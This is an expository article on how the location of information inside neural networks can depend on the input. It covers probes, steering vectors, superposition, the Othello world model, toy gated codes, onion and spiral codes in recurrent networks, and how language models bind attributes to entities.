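# Context-Addressed Representations: When the Location of Information in a Neural Network Depends on the Input

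## What probes and steering vectors assume about where information is kept

Linear probes and steering vectors, two standard tools for reading and changing the information inside a neural network, both assume that the network keeps a given piece of information in the same place whatever the input. In a context-addressed representation, the place depends on the rest of the input. For example, a network that tracks the discs on a game board could mark a black disc the same way throughout the game, or one way on black's turns and the opposite way on white's. Someone who looks for a single mark will find it in the first network, but may well conclude that the second doesn't record colour at all.

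### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Attention heads move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one token position at a time. Both read from the stream through linear maps and add their output to it.

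The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Different components can therefore write into different subspaces without interfering with each other, and what one component writes stays until a later one removes it. The architecture doesn't single out individual coordinates, so researchers look for information along directions, which may lie at any angle to the coordinate axes.

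### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and that someone can name or measure: the text is in French, the review is positive. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In the form that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it, an activation h is a weighted sum

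h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

where xᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is also an argument from architecture. Most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, which it could not do with a feature stored in some more tangled way.

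Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three of the meanings "linear" has had in this literature. A feature may be called linear because the differences between matched pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all lie along one line, because a linear probe can measure it, or because adding a vector changes it and leaves other features alone. They prove that a suitable inner product (the rule for measuring angles between vectors) connects the three, but only for the last layer, just before the model picks a word. Under their definition, a concept is linearly represented only if the difference vector points the same way for every pair of contexts that differ in that concept alone, so a concept whose direction depends on the context doesn't count.

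*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are linear directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are. The strong form has clear counterexamples, since language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't linear can be treated as one the hypothesis doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, location, feature and dataset. Under their formulation, a feature is linear if there is one matrix W and one offset b such that Wh + b predicts the feature with a small average error over the dataset. The same W and b apply to every input, so whether the error can be small depends on which inputs the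 dataset mixes together.

### Superposition

An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Superposition uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions. The features interfere with each other, because reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other feature active on the same input. Superposition therefore works when few features are active at a time.

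The number of dimensions needed to store a set of features depends on how they are decoded. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider m features of which at most k are active at once. With an arbitrary decoder, a width on the order of k log(m/k) is enough. With a linear decoder, the width has to grow almost as fast as k² (they prove a lower bound of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) and an upper bound of order k² log m). Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the width needed with an arbitrary decoder and roughly quadruples it with a linear one. A network can thus store features linearly, as a weighted sum of directions, in a form that no linear probe can read accurately.

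The same work distinguishes the direction a network writes a feature along from the direction a probe reads it along. Even if the written directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a probe can read "cat" perfectly if the probe's direction is perpendicular to the written direction for "happy". A mismatch between the best reading direction and the best steering direction is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a feature's location depends on context. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found such mismatches when it compared several ways of extracting a direction from Llama-3.1-70B. How well a direction separated the classes did not always match how well it controlled the model.

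### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. Alain and Bengio introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a way to see what each layer contributes. For a yes-or-no feature its prediction is

sign(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w a learned weight vector and b a learned offset. Geometrically, the probe cuts activation space with a flat boundary and reports which side h falls on. A fixed probe uses the same w and b on every input.

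There is a cheaper way to get a direction, which needs no training. Collect activations from inputs that have the feature and from inputs that lack it, and subtract the averages:

d = mean(h with the feature) − mean(h without it)

This difference-of-means direction can serve as a probe, but its main use is as a steering vector, a vector that someone adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour:

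h′ = h + αd

The number α sets how strongly the vector is applied. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026), which studies models that reason about speech, uses a typical shared vector. It averages the difference between activations with and without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning over an auxiliary set of spoken examples, then adds the result for every test input. Computing a new vector for each input requires extra passes through the model, so convenience is a good part of why people use fixed vectors.

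Both tools assume that the direction, w or d, does not depend on the input. Whoever applies them chooses a layer, a token position (often by a rule, such as "the last token of the prompt") and a direction in advance, and all three stay the same whatever the text says. *MetaSteer* (2026) drops this assumption by using the displacement α(x,c)d(x,c), so that both strength and direction can change with the instruction x as well as the concept c.

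The assumption about location matters even for the choice of layer. In the studies of sentiment, political perspective and similar features that Lee and colleagues collect, probing and steering work best around the middle of the network; in one 28-layer model the best layer was the 15th. A researcher can find the best layer once and keep using it, but a location that changes with the input is harder to handle, and averaging can hide it. If half of the examples carry the feature along a direction d and the other half along −d, the halves cancel in the difference of means, leaving no steering vector.

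### Attention as two separate jobs

Part of a transformer chooses afresh on every input where to take information from. An attention head reads from the residual stream at some token positions and writes to the stream at another. It does so with four learned matrices that split into two pairs. The query and key matrices decide where to read: the current token i produces a query vector, each token j up to and including i produces a key vector, and the better the match between query and key, the larger the weight Aᵢⱼ. The value and output matrices decide what the head copies and how it writes the copy. Leaving out scaling factors, with xⱼ for the residual stream at token j,

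Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (W_Q xᵢ · W_K xⱼ)

output at token i = W_O (Aᵢ₁W_V x₁ + Aᵢ₂W_V x₂ + …)

Softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two jobs are separable. All four matrices stay fixed after training, but the head recomputes the weights A for each text.

When an attention head copies information, the location it reads from can vary with the input while the location it writes to stays the same. For example, a head can copy a name from the third token in one sentence and from the ninth in another, and write it along the same direction at the last token both times. A fixed probe on the last token would then work on both sentences, but a probe on the third token would work only on the first.

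### Interchange interventions

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a small network in which a probe recovers information that has no effect on the output. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, can test whether the network uses the information. It runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces an activation in the base run with the corresponding activation from the source run. If the output changes in the way it should when one particular value changes and nothing else does, the activation carried that value and the network used it.

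Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give an example with Llama-3.1-8B. They ask the model for the month two months after April (the base run) and the month six months after October (the source run). They then replace only the part of the base run's activation that encodes the starting month with the same part from the source run, and the model answers "December", two months after October. To isolate that part, they search for a subspace of the residual stream with at most eight dimensions and swap only the activation's components within it.

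At the last token, the swap works almost every time just before the MLP of layer 18, but just after it the success rate for the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points. This is because the model has by then begun to combine the month with the number of months to add, which reaches the last token only at layer 15.

### Location, selector and what can vary

A location here means the layer, token position, component and direction at which someone can read a piece of information. A selector is the part of the input or context that determines where the network keeps a value. A representation is context-addressed when the location of a value depends on a selector. If the layer is fixed, the token position, component and direction can still vary.

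The first is the token position. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the language model OLMo-2-13B has to complete a passive sentence with the subject of an active one ("the linguist will see the student"). Patching works at the subject's token in early layers and at the final token in late layers. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) traces a similar path for questions about where objects stand, from the tokens that give the locations to the mentions of the objects in the question and then to the final token. In both cases the information moves between tokens across layers. If it is at the same tokens in the same layers on every input, a probe at a well-chosen layer and token works just as well. Context-addressing requires that the right token at a given layer differ between inputs. *Who Is Left of Whom?* reports that the most effective tokens also depend on the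 input condition, but this is weak evidence for a selector inside a single model, because the conditions include a comparison of a vision-language model with a text-only one.

The component that handles a value can also change with the input. A different attention head may copy the value, different MLP neurons may respond to it or, in models that route each token to a few of many sub-networks, a different sub-network may process it. The direction that encodes the value can also change while the layer, token and component stay the same. This case is the most awkward for a probe, because it reads the right activations with the wrong weights.

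### Absent, not linearly readable, or readable along changing directions

A fixed linear probe can fail for at least three reasons. The activation may not contain the information, in which case no decoder could recover it. The activation may contain the information in a form that no linear probe can read. Or the information may be linearly readable in every context, but along a direction that differs between contexts, whereas a fixed probe needs one direction that works in all of them.

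It is hard to establish that a model lacks some information, because a failed probe rules out only the kind of code that the probe can read. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the circle of months at the last token before layers 22 to 25, although their interventions show that the model has the answer by layer 18. At that point the answer is an ordinary sum (six plus eight for "six months after August"), which the model converts to a month in later layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of a code that linear probes cannot read, in which two rarely active features share a single dimension. A simple non-linear decoder recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

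A small network trained on the board game Othello shows how easily one can mistake the third situation for the second. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of legal moves, without giving it the rules or a view of the board, and then probed it for whether each tile was black, white or empty. The error of their linear probes never fell below 20%, but non-linear probes reduced it to 1.7%, so they concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

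Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels black and white with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. At the layer where this worked best, a linear probe for black, white and empty reached 74.8% accuracy, a non-linear one 98.7%, and a linear probe for mine, yours and empty 99.6%. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of the others at random would also score about 75%, because roughly half of the tiles are empty over the course of a game.

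Here the selector is whose turn it is. "Black" lies along the "mine" direction on black's turns and along the "yours" direction on white's turns, so a black/white probe trained on all turns together has to average the two. Splitting the data by turn removes this problem. The mine/yours probe has an overall error of 0.4%, so it must be at least about 99% accurate on black's turns alone, where it is a black/white probe. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, so black's moves reach the current position through different heads on alternate turns.

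The network also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" vector to the residual stream, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without intervention and 0.12 with the earlier work's more complex gradient-based edits. A fixed vector for "black" could not do this, because the vector that makes a disc black when black is to move would make it white when white is to move.

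The direction for "mine" is the same on every move, so the network has a fixed code for whether a disc is "mine". The same numbers are a context-addressed code for the disc's colour, because a reader who wants the colour also needs to know whose turn it is. Which description applies depends on the feature the reader wants to know, which is why Lee and colleagues insist on naming the feature before asking whether it is linear.

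## Gated and conditional codes in small networks

In the Othello network, the direction that means "black" depends on whose turn it is. The location of information can depend on a selector in other ways, some of which cause more problems for fixed probes and fixed steering vectors than others. Three toy codes, small enough to check by hand, show these differences exactly.

Each code stores a value v (+1 or −1) under a selector c (0 or 1). The two are independent, and each is equally likely to take either value. Two perpendicular unit vectors in activation space, d₀ and d₁, define "slot 0" and "slot 1", which are the activation's components s₀ and s₁ along them. A later layer has access to c and uses it to read v correctly. Steering works if it changes what that layer reads.

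### Code A: the spare slot is empty

h = v·d_c

The value v goes into slot 0 when c = 0 and into slot 1 when c = 1, and the other slot holds zero. The mean activation is (d₀ + d₁)/2 for v = +1 and −(d₀ + d₁)/2 for v = −1, so the pooled difference of means is d₀ + d₁. A linear probe that uses this vector adds the two slots. Since one slot is always zero, the probe outputs exactly v on every input, which shows that a linear probe can recover a value even when its location depends on the input.

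The probe needs training examples from both contexts. If it were trained only on inputs with c = 0, it would learn d₀ and output zero whenever c = 1.

Steering along d₀ alone changes v when c = 0 but has no effect when c = 1, because the later layer then reads slot 1. Adding 2(d₀ + d₁) turns −1 into +1 in both contexts, but it also leaves a 2 in the slot that should be empty. A layer that reads only the selected slot is unaffected by the extra 2, but one that reads code A by adding the slots, which works just as well on ordinary inputs, would get 3 instead of 1.

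### Code B: the spare slot holds something else

h = v·d_c + u·d₁₋c

Here u is a second value, also +1 or −1 and independent of the rest, stored in whichever slot v does not occupy. The pooled difference of means is still d₀ + d₁ because u averages out. Used as a probe, however, this vector now outputs zero whenever v and u differ. A probe along d₀ alone recovers v when c = 0 and u when c = 1. Since u equals v half of the time, this probe gives the correct value of v on 75% of inputs.

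No decoder, linear or nonlinear, can do better from the two slots alone. The slots contain no information about c, so if slot 0 holds +1 and slot 1 holds −1, v is equally likely to be +1 (with c = 0) or −1 (with c = 1).

Suppose the activation also records c, along a third perpendicular direction. All the information is now present, and v equals s₀ when c = 0 and s₁ when c = 1. This function is called a multiplexer, and no linear threshold computes it. A linear probe's score has the form w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂c + b. When c = 0, the score must be higher for the slots (+1, −1) than for (−1, +1), which requires w₀ > w₁. When c = 1 it must be lower, which requires w₁ > w₀. Any linear probe therefore gets at least one of the eight equally likely cases wrong, which caps its accuracy at 87.5%. The score 2s₀ + s₁ − 2c reaches that ceiling:

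| c | v | u | s₀ | s₁ | Probe on slot 0 alone | 2s₀ + s₁ − 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | right | 3, right |
| 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | right | 1, right |
| 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | right | −1, right |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | right | −3, right |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | right | 1, right |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | wrong | −3, wrong |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | wrong | −1, right |
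| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | right | −5, right |

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, would not find this boundary. The problem is symmetrical between the slots, so the trained probe gives them equal weight. It therefore performs at chance when the slots disagree, and its overall accuracy is 75%.

A probe that multiplies by the selector, (1 − c)s₀ + c·s₁, is right in all eight cases. A network can do the same with one hidden layer. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, describe how a neuron can compute "x and y" for two variables that are 0 or 1: it outputs ReLU(x + y − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In small trained networks they found a softer version, with a learned threshold in place of the 1. If the slots hold bits b₀ and b₁ (0 or 1 in place of −1 or +1), two such neurons are enough to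 read code B:

ReLU(b₀ − c) + ReLU(b₁ + c − 1)

When c = 0, the first term equals b₀ and the second is zero, and when c = 1, the first is zero and the second equals b₁. After this layer, the value lies along the same direction for every input, so a fixed probe that fails at one layer can succeed at the next.

Steering is harder to repair. Adding 2(d₀ + d₁) raises u and v by the same amount in both contexts, so if both were −1, both become +1. Adding 2d₀ changes v when c = 0 but changes u when c = 1. Changing v alone in both contexts requires adding 2d_c, which depends on the selector.

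### Code C: the sign flips

h = v·d₀ when c = 0, and h = −v·d₀ when c = 1

The differences of means in the two contexts cancel, so the pooled difference is zero and a fixed probe on this direction performs at chance. If c is also readable, such as along d₁, some flat boundary classifies three of the four combinations of v and c correctly, but logistic regression still sets all its weights to zero. Multiplying s₀ by +1 when c = 0 and by −1 when c = 1 always recovers v.

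Steering all inputs with a d₀ taken from examples with c = 0 pushes v up in one context and down by the same amount in the other. The average effect is zero, although the effect on each input is as strong as intended. The Othello network's code for black and white follows this pattern.

### When training lines up the two contexts

The angle between a feature's direction in one context and its direction in the other separates these codes from an ordinary fixed one. The cosine of that angle is 1 for a fixed direction, 0 for codes A and B, and −1 for code C. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, show how this cosine determines whether a probe carries over. A probe trained in one context and tested in the other, with its threshold re-centred there, has an error of roughly

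Φ(−‖u‖ cos θ / 2σ)

where u is the difference between the class means in the new context, σ is the spread of the probe's outputs there, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a cosine of zero the error is 50%, and below zero the probe is worse than guessing. The formula is about transfer between contexts. Code A has a cosine of zero, and yet a probe trained on both contexts reads it perfectly.

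The cosine also depends on how much of a code reverses between contexts. The part of an activation that depends on v is the sum of a component that is the same in both contexts and a component that reverses between them. If the two are perpendicular, and ν is the ratio of the reversing component's squared size to the constant one's, then cos θ = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). Code A has equal amounts of each (ν = 1), while code C has only the reversing component.

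For a simplified network with two linear layers, Yang and colleagues solve the course of training exactly. The cosine ends at

(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ is the same ratio computed for the inputs and ν_y the ratio for the outputs the network has to produce. If either is zero, the two directions end up parallel. A network trained only to report v and c separately has ν_y = 0, so in this setting it would learn a fixed direction for each. Context-dependent directions survive only if both the inputs and the required outputs contain v in combination with c.

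Real networks fall short of this ideal. Yang and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network on images of coloured shapes, and the cosine rose and fell during training before levelling off well below 1. They also proved that, in very wide networks, applying either of two common non-linear functions, ReLU or the S-shaped erf, makes the directions less parallel. They found the same effect in DINOv3, a vision model, and Gemma 4, a language model. Removing the non-linearity made linear probes generalise better in both models.

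### Storing a sequence by magnitude

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps everything it will need later in one state vector of fixed size. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, asked how such a network stores a list. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update their state by the rule

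hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

where uₜ is new content computed from the current token and the old state, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the gate zₜ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each dimension. A gate near 1 replaces the old content of its dimension, and a gate near 0 preserves it. The task was to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order, with each token the network produced serving as its next input. The smallest networks, with 48 dimensions, repeated 95% of test sequences without a mistake, and those with 128 or more repeated practically all of them.

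Csordás and colleagues tested the obvious hypothesis that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace of the final state. They used interchange interventions with a variant of distributed alignment search, which learns which subspace to swap. They replaced the contents of the supposed subspaces for some positions with those from another sequence, and counted a success only if the network then produced exactly the intended mixture of the two sequences. The interventions worked in the networks with 512 and 1,024 dimensions but failed in the small ones.

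The next hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. Pairs would suit a network that receives its own last output as input, because it could look up the pair that begins with that token and output the second token. Repeated tokens in a list make this lookup ambiguous, so pairs could not be the whole mechanism. Swapping pairs worked in the networks with 256 dimensions and about half the time in those with 128, but failed in those with 48 and 64.

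In the largest networks, gates shut abruptly at different positions, which fixed each token in its own set of dimensions. In a network with 64 dimensions, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token was stored in the same dimensions at a smaller scale than the previous token. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because a decoder has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

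A toy version that they built shows how this works. It multiplies the vector of each successive token by a further factor of 0.4 and adds everything up:

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃ + 0.064x₄ + …

The factors after the first sum to less than 0.67, so the first token dominates and a classifier can identify it. The network outputs that token and subtracts its vector, which leaves the second token dominant, and then repeats the process. For the list "b, a, a", the state is b's vector plus 0.56 times a's vector. The network outputs "b" and subtracts its vector, leaving 0.56 times a's vector. It then outputs "a" and subtracts 0.4 times a's vector, leaving 0.16 times a's vector, and outputs "a" again.

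A linear probe struggles with this code. If the token vectors are perpendicular and of length one, a probe could try to use the component along a's vector to tell whether "a" is the second token. When it is, the component lies between 0.4 and 0.67, or between 1.4 and 1.67 if "a" is also the first token. When it isn't, the component lies between 0 and 0.27, or between 1 and 1.27 if "a" is the first token. These ranges alternate, so no single threshold on the component separates the two cases. The direction for "a" is the same at every position, but a decoder has to identify the earlier tokens before it can interpret the component along that direction.

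To test the onion hypothesis in the trained networks, Csordás and colleagues edited one token at a time. They added to the state the difference between a learned vector for the new token and one for the old token, multiplied by a learned scale for that position:

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (x_new − x_old), with sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b

The vectors g, γ, β and b are the same for all positions, so the edit can succeed only if the scale follows a regular pattern. At 64 dimensions it produced the intended sequence 87% of the time. When they fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the learned decay, the success rate dropped to 21%. The accuracies for all sizes, together with those of several probes on the final state, were:

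| Dimensions of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, one subspace per token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap, one subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Non-linear probe (MLP) | 2% | 4% | 55% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion probe | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

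The onion probe identifies the dominant token, subtracts it at the learned scale and repeats. At 64 dimensions it decodes 97% of sequences, while an ordinary non-linear probe, which must produce the whole sequence in one step, decodes 4%. A non-linear probe can therefore fail even when the information is present, although researchers often take such a failure as a sign that it is missing.

Lack of space only partly explains the onion code. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, which are hard to fit into 64 dimensions as separate directions, whereas the onion code needs only 30 directions. But Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the list, so they could not peel. With 64 dimensions, these networks still solved the task perfectly. They stored pairs of tokens in linear subspaces (swapping the pairs worked 95% of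 the time), and a linear probe decoded 89% of sequences. Networks with the same number of dimensions thus learned a linear code or an onion code depending on how they would later read the list. Since the subspace method can succeed at this size, its failure on the onion networks was not due to a weakness of the method.

The evidence is less clear for the large networks. The onion edit works on them 94 to 95% of the time, even though swapping subspaces shows that they have linear codes. Csordás and colleagues suspect that a mixture of decay rates across many dimensions can imitate gates that shut one after another. A successful onion edit therefore doesn't prove that the network itself uses an onion code. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) raises a more general form of this concern. It matched a network's activations to a hypothesised algorithm and found that a flexible non-linear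 map gave near-perfect results throughout training, whereas the success of a linear map followed the network's performance more closely. The onion edit is much less flexible than that non-linear map. It reached only 41% on the 64-dimensional networks that could not peel, so it does not fit every code. For the small networks with feedback, the onion code is the only one of the three hypotheses that has not been ruled out.

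### Later work on the onion code

Lee and colleagues list the onion code among the counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also cites it in arguing that the hypothesis is a useful approximation that holds in some settings. It is unclear how widely the onion code occurs. It suits a list that a network will read in order or in reverse, but it doesn't allow access to an arbitrary item, and Csordás and colleagues demonstrated it only in GRUs on random sequences.

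In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested the onion hypothesis in an LSTM, another kind of gated recurrent network, trained to repeat real English words one phoneme (speech sound) at a time. They isolated each phoneme's contribution by subtracting the network's state before the phoneme from its state after it. As the hypothesis predicts, contributions were largest for the first phoneme and shrank along the word. However, the direction of a given phoneme's contribution changed with its position, so that directions were similar at neighbouring positions and nearly perpendicular at distant ones.

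They therefore proposed a spiral code, in which a phoneme's direction rotates steadily as its scale shrinks, and tested it by editing the state to replace one phoneme with another. When the edit was meant to produce a made-up word, the spiral method succeeded 72% of the time, the onion method 63%, and the better of two subspace methods 17%. When the edit was meant to restore a real word, the success rates were 93%, 90% and 23%. The spiral method's lead came mostly from the fourth phoneme onwards, where the scales are too similar to tell positions apart.

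The rotation accounts for the improvement. Adding it to a steadily decaying scale raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, and the spiral edit has fewer adjustable parameters than the onion edit. The evidence comes from a single trained network, though, so it doesn't show how common spirals are. Momeni and colleagues also found that responses to successive phonemes shrank along a word in electrode recordings from the human auditory cortex, but the data were not sufficient to test for the rotation.

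In the spiral code, the direction that represents a phoneme depends on a selector, the phoneme's position in the word. A probe trained on a phoneme in first position would be nearly useless for the same phoneme in late positions. But the direction changes with position by a simple rule, so anyone who knows the position can work out the direction. This is a milder problem than an arbitrary direction for each context.

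Whether transformers use magnitude in a similar way is largely open. Csordás and colleagues think it possible, because language models also have to fit very many features into a relatively small residual stream. One piece of evidence points the other way, although it concerns a token's position in the text rather than the contents of a list. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines a group of attention heads that write position into the residual stream a second time, in dimensions that the original position code does not occupy. The size of what these heads write correlates only weakly with position (at most 0.31). Their output instead traces a smooth curve along two fixed axes. Position accounts for 90 to 99% of the variance in this output, so a later layer can read position from a fixed location without also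 picking up the token's identity.

### A neuron that changes what other neurons do

A selector can also change which components respond to a piece of text. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied an early example, a neuron in the small language model Pythia 70M that is active on German text. They call it a context neuron. A threshold on this neuron alone separates German from English with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.97.

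They measured the neuron's effect by fixing its activation at its average on English text, which raised the model's prediction error on German by more than 10%. To isolate the direct effect, they changed the neuron but held all later layers at their activations from a normal run, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the output changed. To isolate the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone and gave the later layers the activations they would have had without it. Both effects were large. The neuron directly makes common German tokens more likely. It also enables neurons in later layers that detect the beginning of a common German sequence and predict how it continues. These later neurons respond only if the German neuron is active, much like the "x and y" neurons that can read code B.

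Much of the German neuron's influence on the output is indirect: it changes the activations that the same sequence of tokens produces in later layers. The size of this indirect effect across all sequences is unknown, because Quirke and colleagues selected 189 three-token sequences on which it was large.

The model learned to predict these sequences early in training, at about the same time as the German neuron appeared, but surprisingly, the predictions did not depend on the neuron at first. The dependence grew gradually over the rest of training, until disabling the neuron more than doubled the error on the selected sequences. The predictions barely improved during this time, so it is unclear what the model gained from the dependence.

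Quirke and colleagues suggest that the gate reduces interference from superposition, because neurons that require German text would mistakenly respond to unrelated text less often. They did not test this explanation. The experiment shows that the later neurons' response is conditional, but not that the model stores the same information elsewhere when the text is in English, as happens in codes A and B when the selector changes.

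## How language models mark which attribute belongs to which entity

"A green square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a green circle" mention the same colours and shapes. If a network represented each scene by adding up the vectors of its features, it would compute green + blue + square + circle both times, and no decoder could recover which shape was green. The problem of representing which attribute belongs to which entity is called the binding problem. Any solution has to make the activations depend on the pairing, so binding is a natural place to look for context-addressed representations.

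### Tensor products of fillers and roles

Paul Smolensky proposed a general solution in 1990, the tensor product representation. It describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. Here the roles are "colour of the square" and "colour of the circle", and the fillers are green and blue. As *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) explains, every filler and every role has its own vector, the tensor product f ⊗ r combines a filler with its role, and the sum of these products represents the whole structure:

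h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The product f ⊗ r is a matrix that contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r. Let green be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let the square's role be (1, 0) and the circle's (0, 1). Each scene then becomes four numbers:

| Scene | Green × square | Blue × square | Green × circle | Blue × circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green square, blue circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
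| Blue square, green circle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the matrix by the square's role vector leaves only the square's two numbers, which are (1, 0) for green in the first scene and (0, 1) for blue in the second. If the role vectors aren't perpendicular, the result also includes some of the circle's colour, so a different vector is needed to recover the square's colour alone. If the circle's role vector is (1, 1), for example, multiplying by (1, −1) recovers the square's colour exactly. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* notes that such unbinding vectors always exist if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

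The drawback is size, because fillers with n dimensions and roles with m dimensions need n × m numbers. If both had 4,096 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Llama 3 8B, one product would have 16.8 million numbers. A network would have to compress the product to fit it into an activation. Circular convolution, one way to do this, sums the entries of the matrix along its diagonals. In the example, it adds the first number to the fourth and the second to the third, which turns the two scenes into (2, 0) and (0, 2). The two codes still differ, but a green square alone now has the same code as a blue circle alone. With long random vectors, such collisions become noise, so decoding is only approximate.

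It is unclear how far real networks work like this. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* adopts the hypothesis that they do and gives evidence that tensor products can approximate their activations. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) builds probes based on the same hypothesis. An earlier survey, *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), reported some signs of tensor products in recurrent networks but largely negative findings for CLIP, a model of images and text.

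### Multiplying by a matrix or adding a tag

Wattenberg and Viégas also describe schemes that need no extra dimensions. In matrix binding, each role has a fixed matrix. If x is the colour of the square and y the colour of the circle, then

h = Ax + By

When A and B are random rotations of a high-dimensional space, A·green and B·green are nearly perpendicular, so a decoder can read the two colours separately. This is a tensor product compressed by a linear map. The full product would keep the two colours in separate blocks of dimensions, while A and B map both into the same n dimensions. This causes interference, because every colour now needs a separate direction for each role.

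Wattenberg and Viégas call these extra directions echo features. An algorithm that searches activations for features would list "green" twice, without showing that the two entries are related. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a hypothetical attention layer that adds a rotated copy of the previous token's content to each token. Toxic content would then have one direction if it came from the current token and another if it came from the previous one. A probe could detect toxicity along either direction, but the two might influence the next word to different degrees, so the best probe could be a poor steering vector.

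Another scheme uses even fewer resources. It adds one tag vector to everything in the first pair and a different one to everything in the second. This fails if the network sums everything into one activation, because the total is green + square + blue + circle + twice each tag, regardless of which colour goes with which shape. Tags work only if the tagged items stay separate, as they already do in a transformer, where each word has its own token position.

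### Binding IDs

Language models do appear to use added tags. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt gave models texts that say, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that a model answers with what they call binding IDs:

1. The model assigns each pair a number k, which does not depend on the particular name or country.
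2. At the name's token, it adds an ID vector for k to the vector for the name: f_E(e) + b_E(k).
3. At the country's token, it adds an ID vector for the same k to the vector for the country: f_A(a) + b_A(k).
4. When a question mentions the name, the model retrieves the attribute whose ID matches.

The vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) may differ, but they link the name to the country because both stand for the same k.

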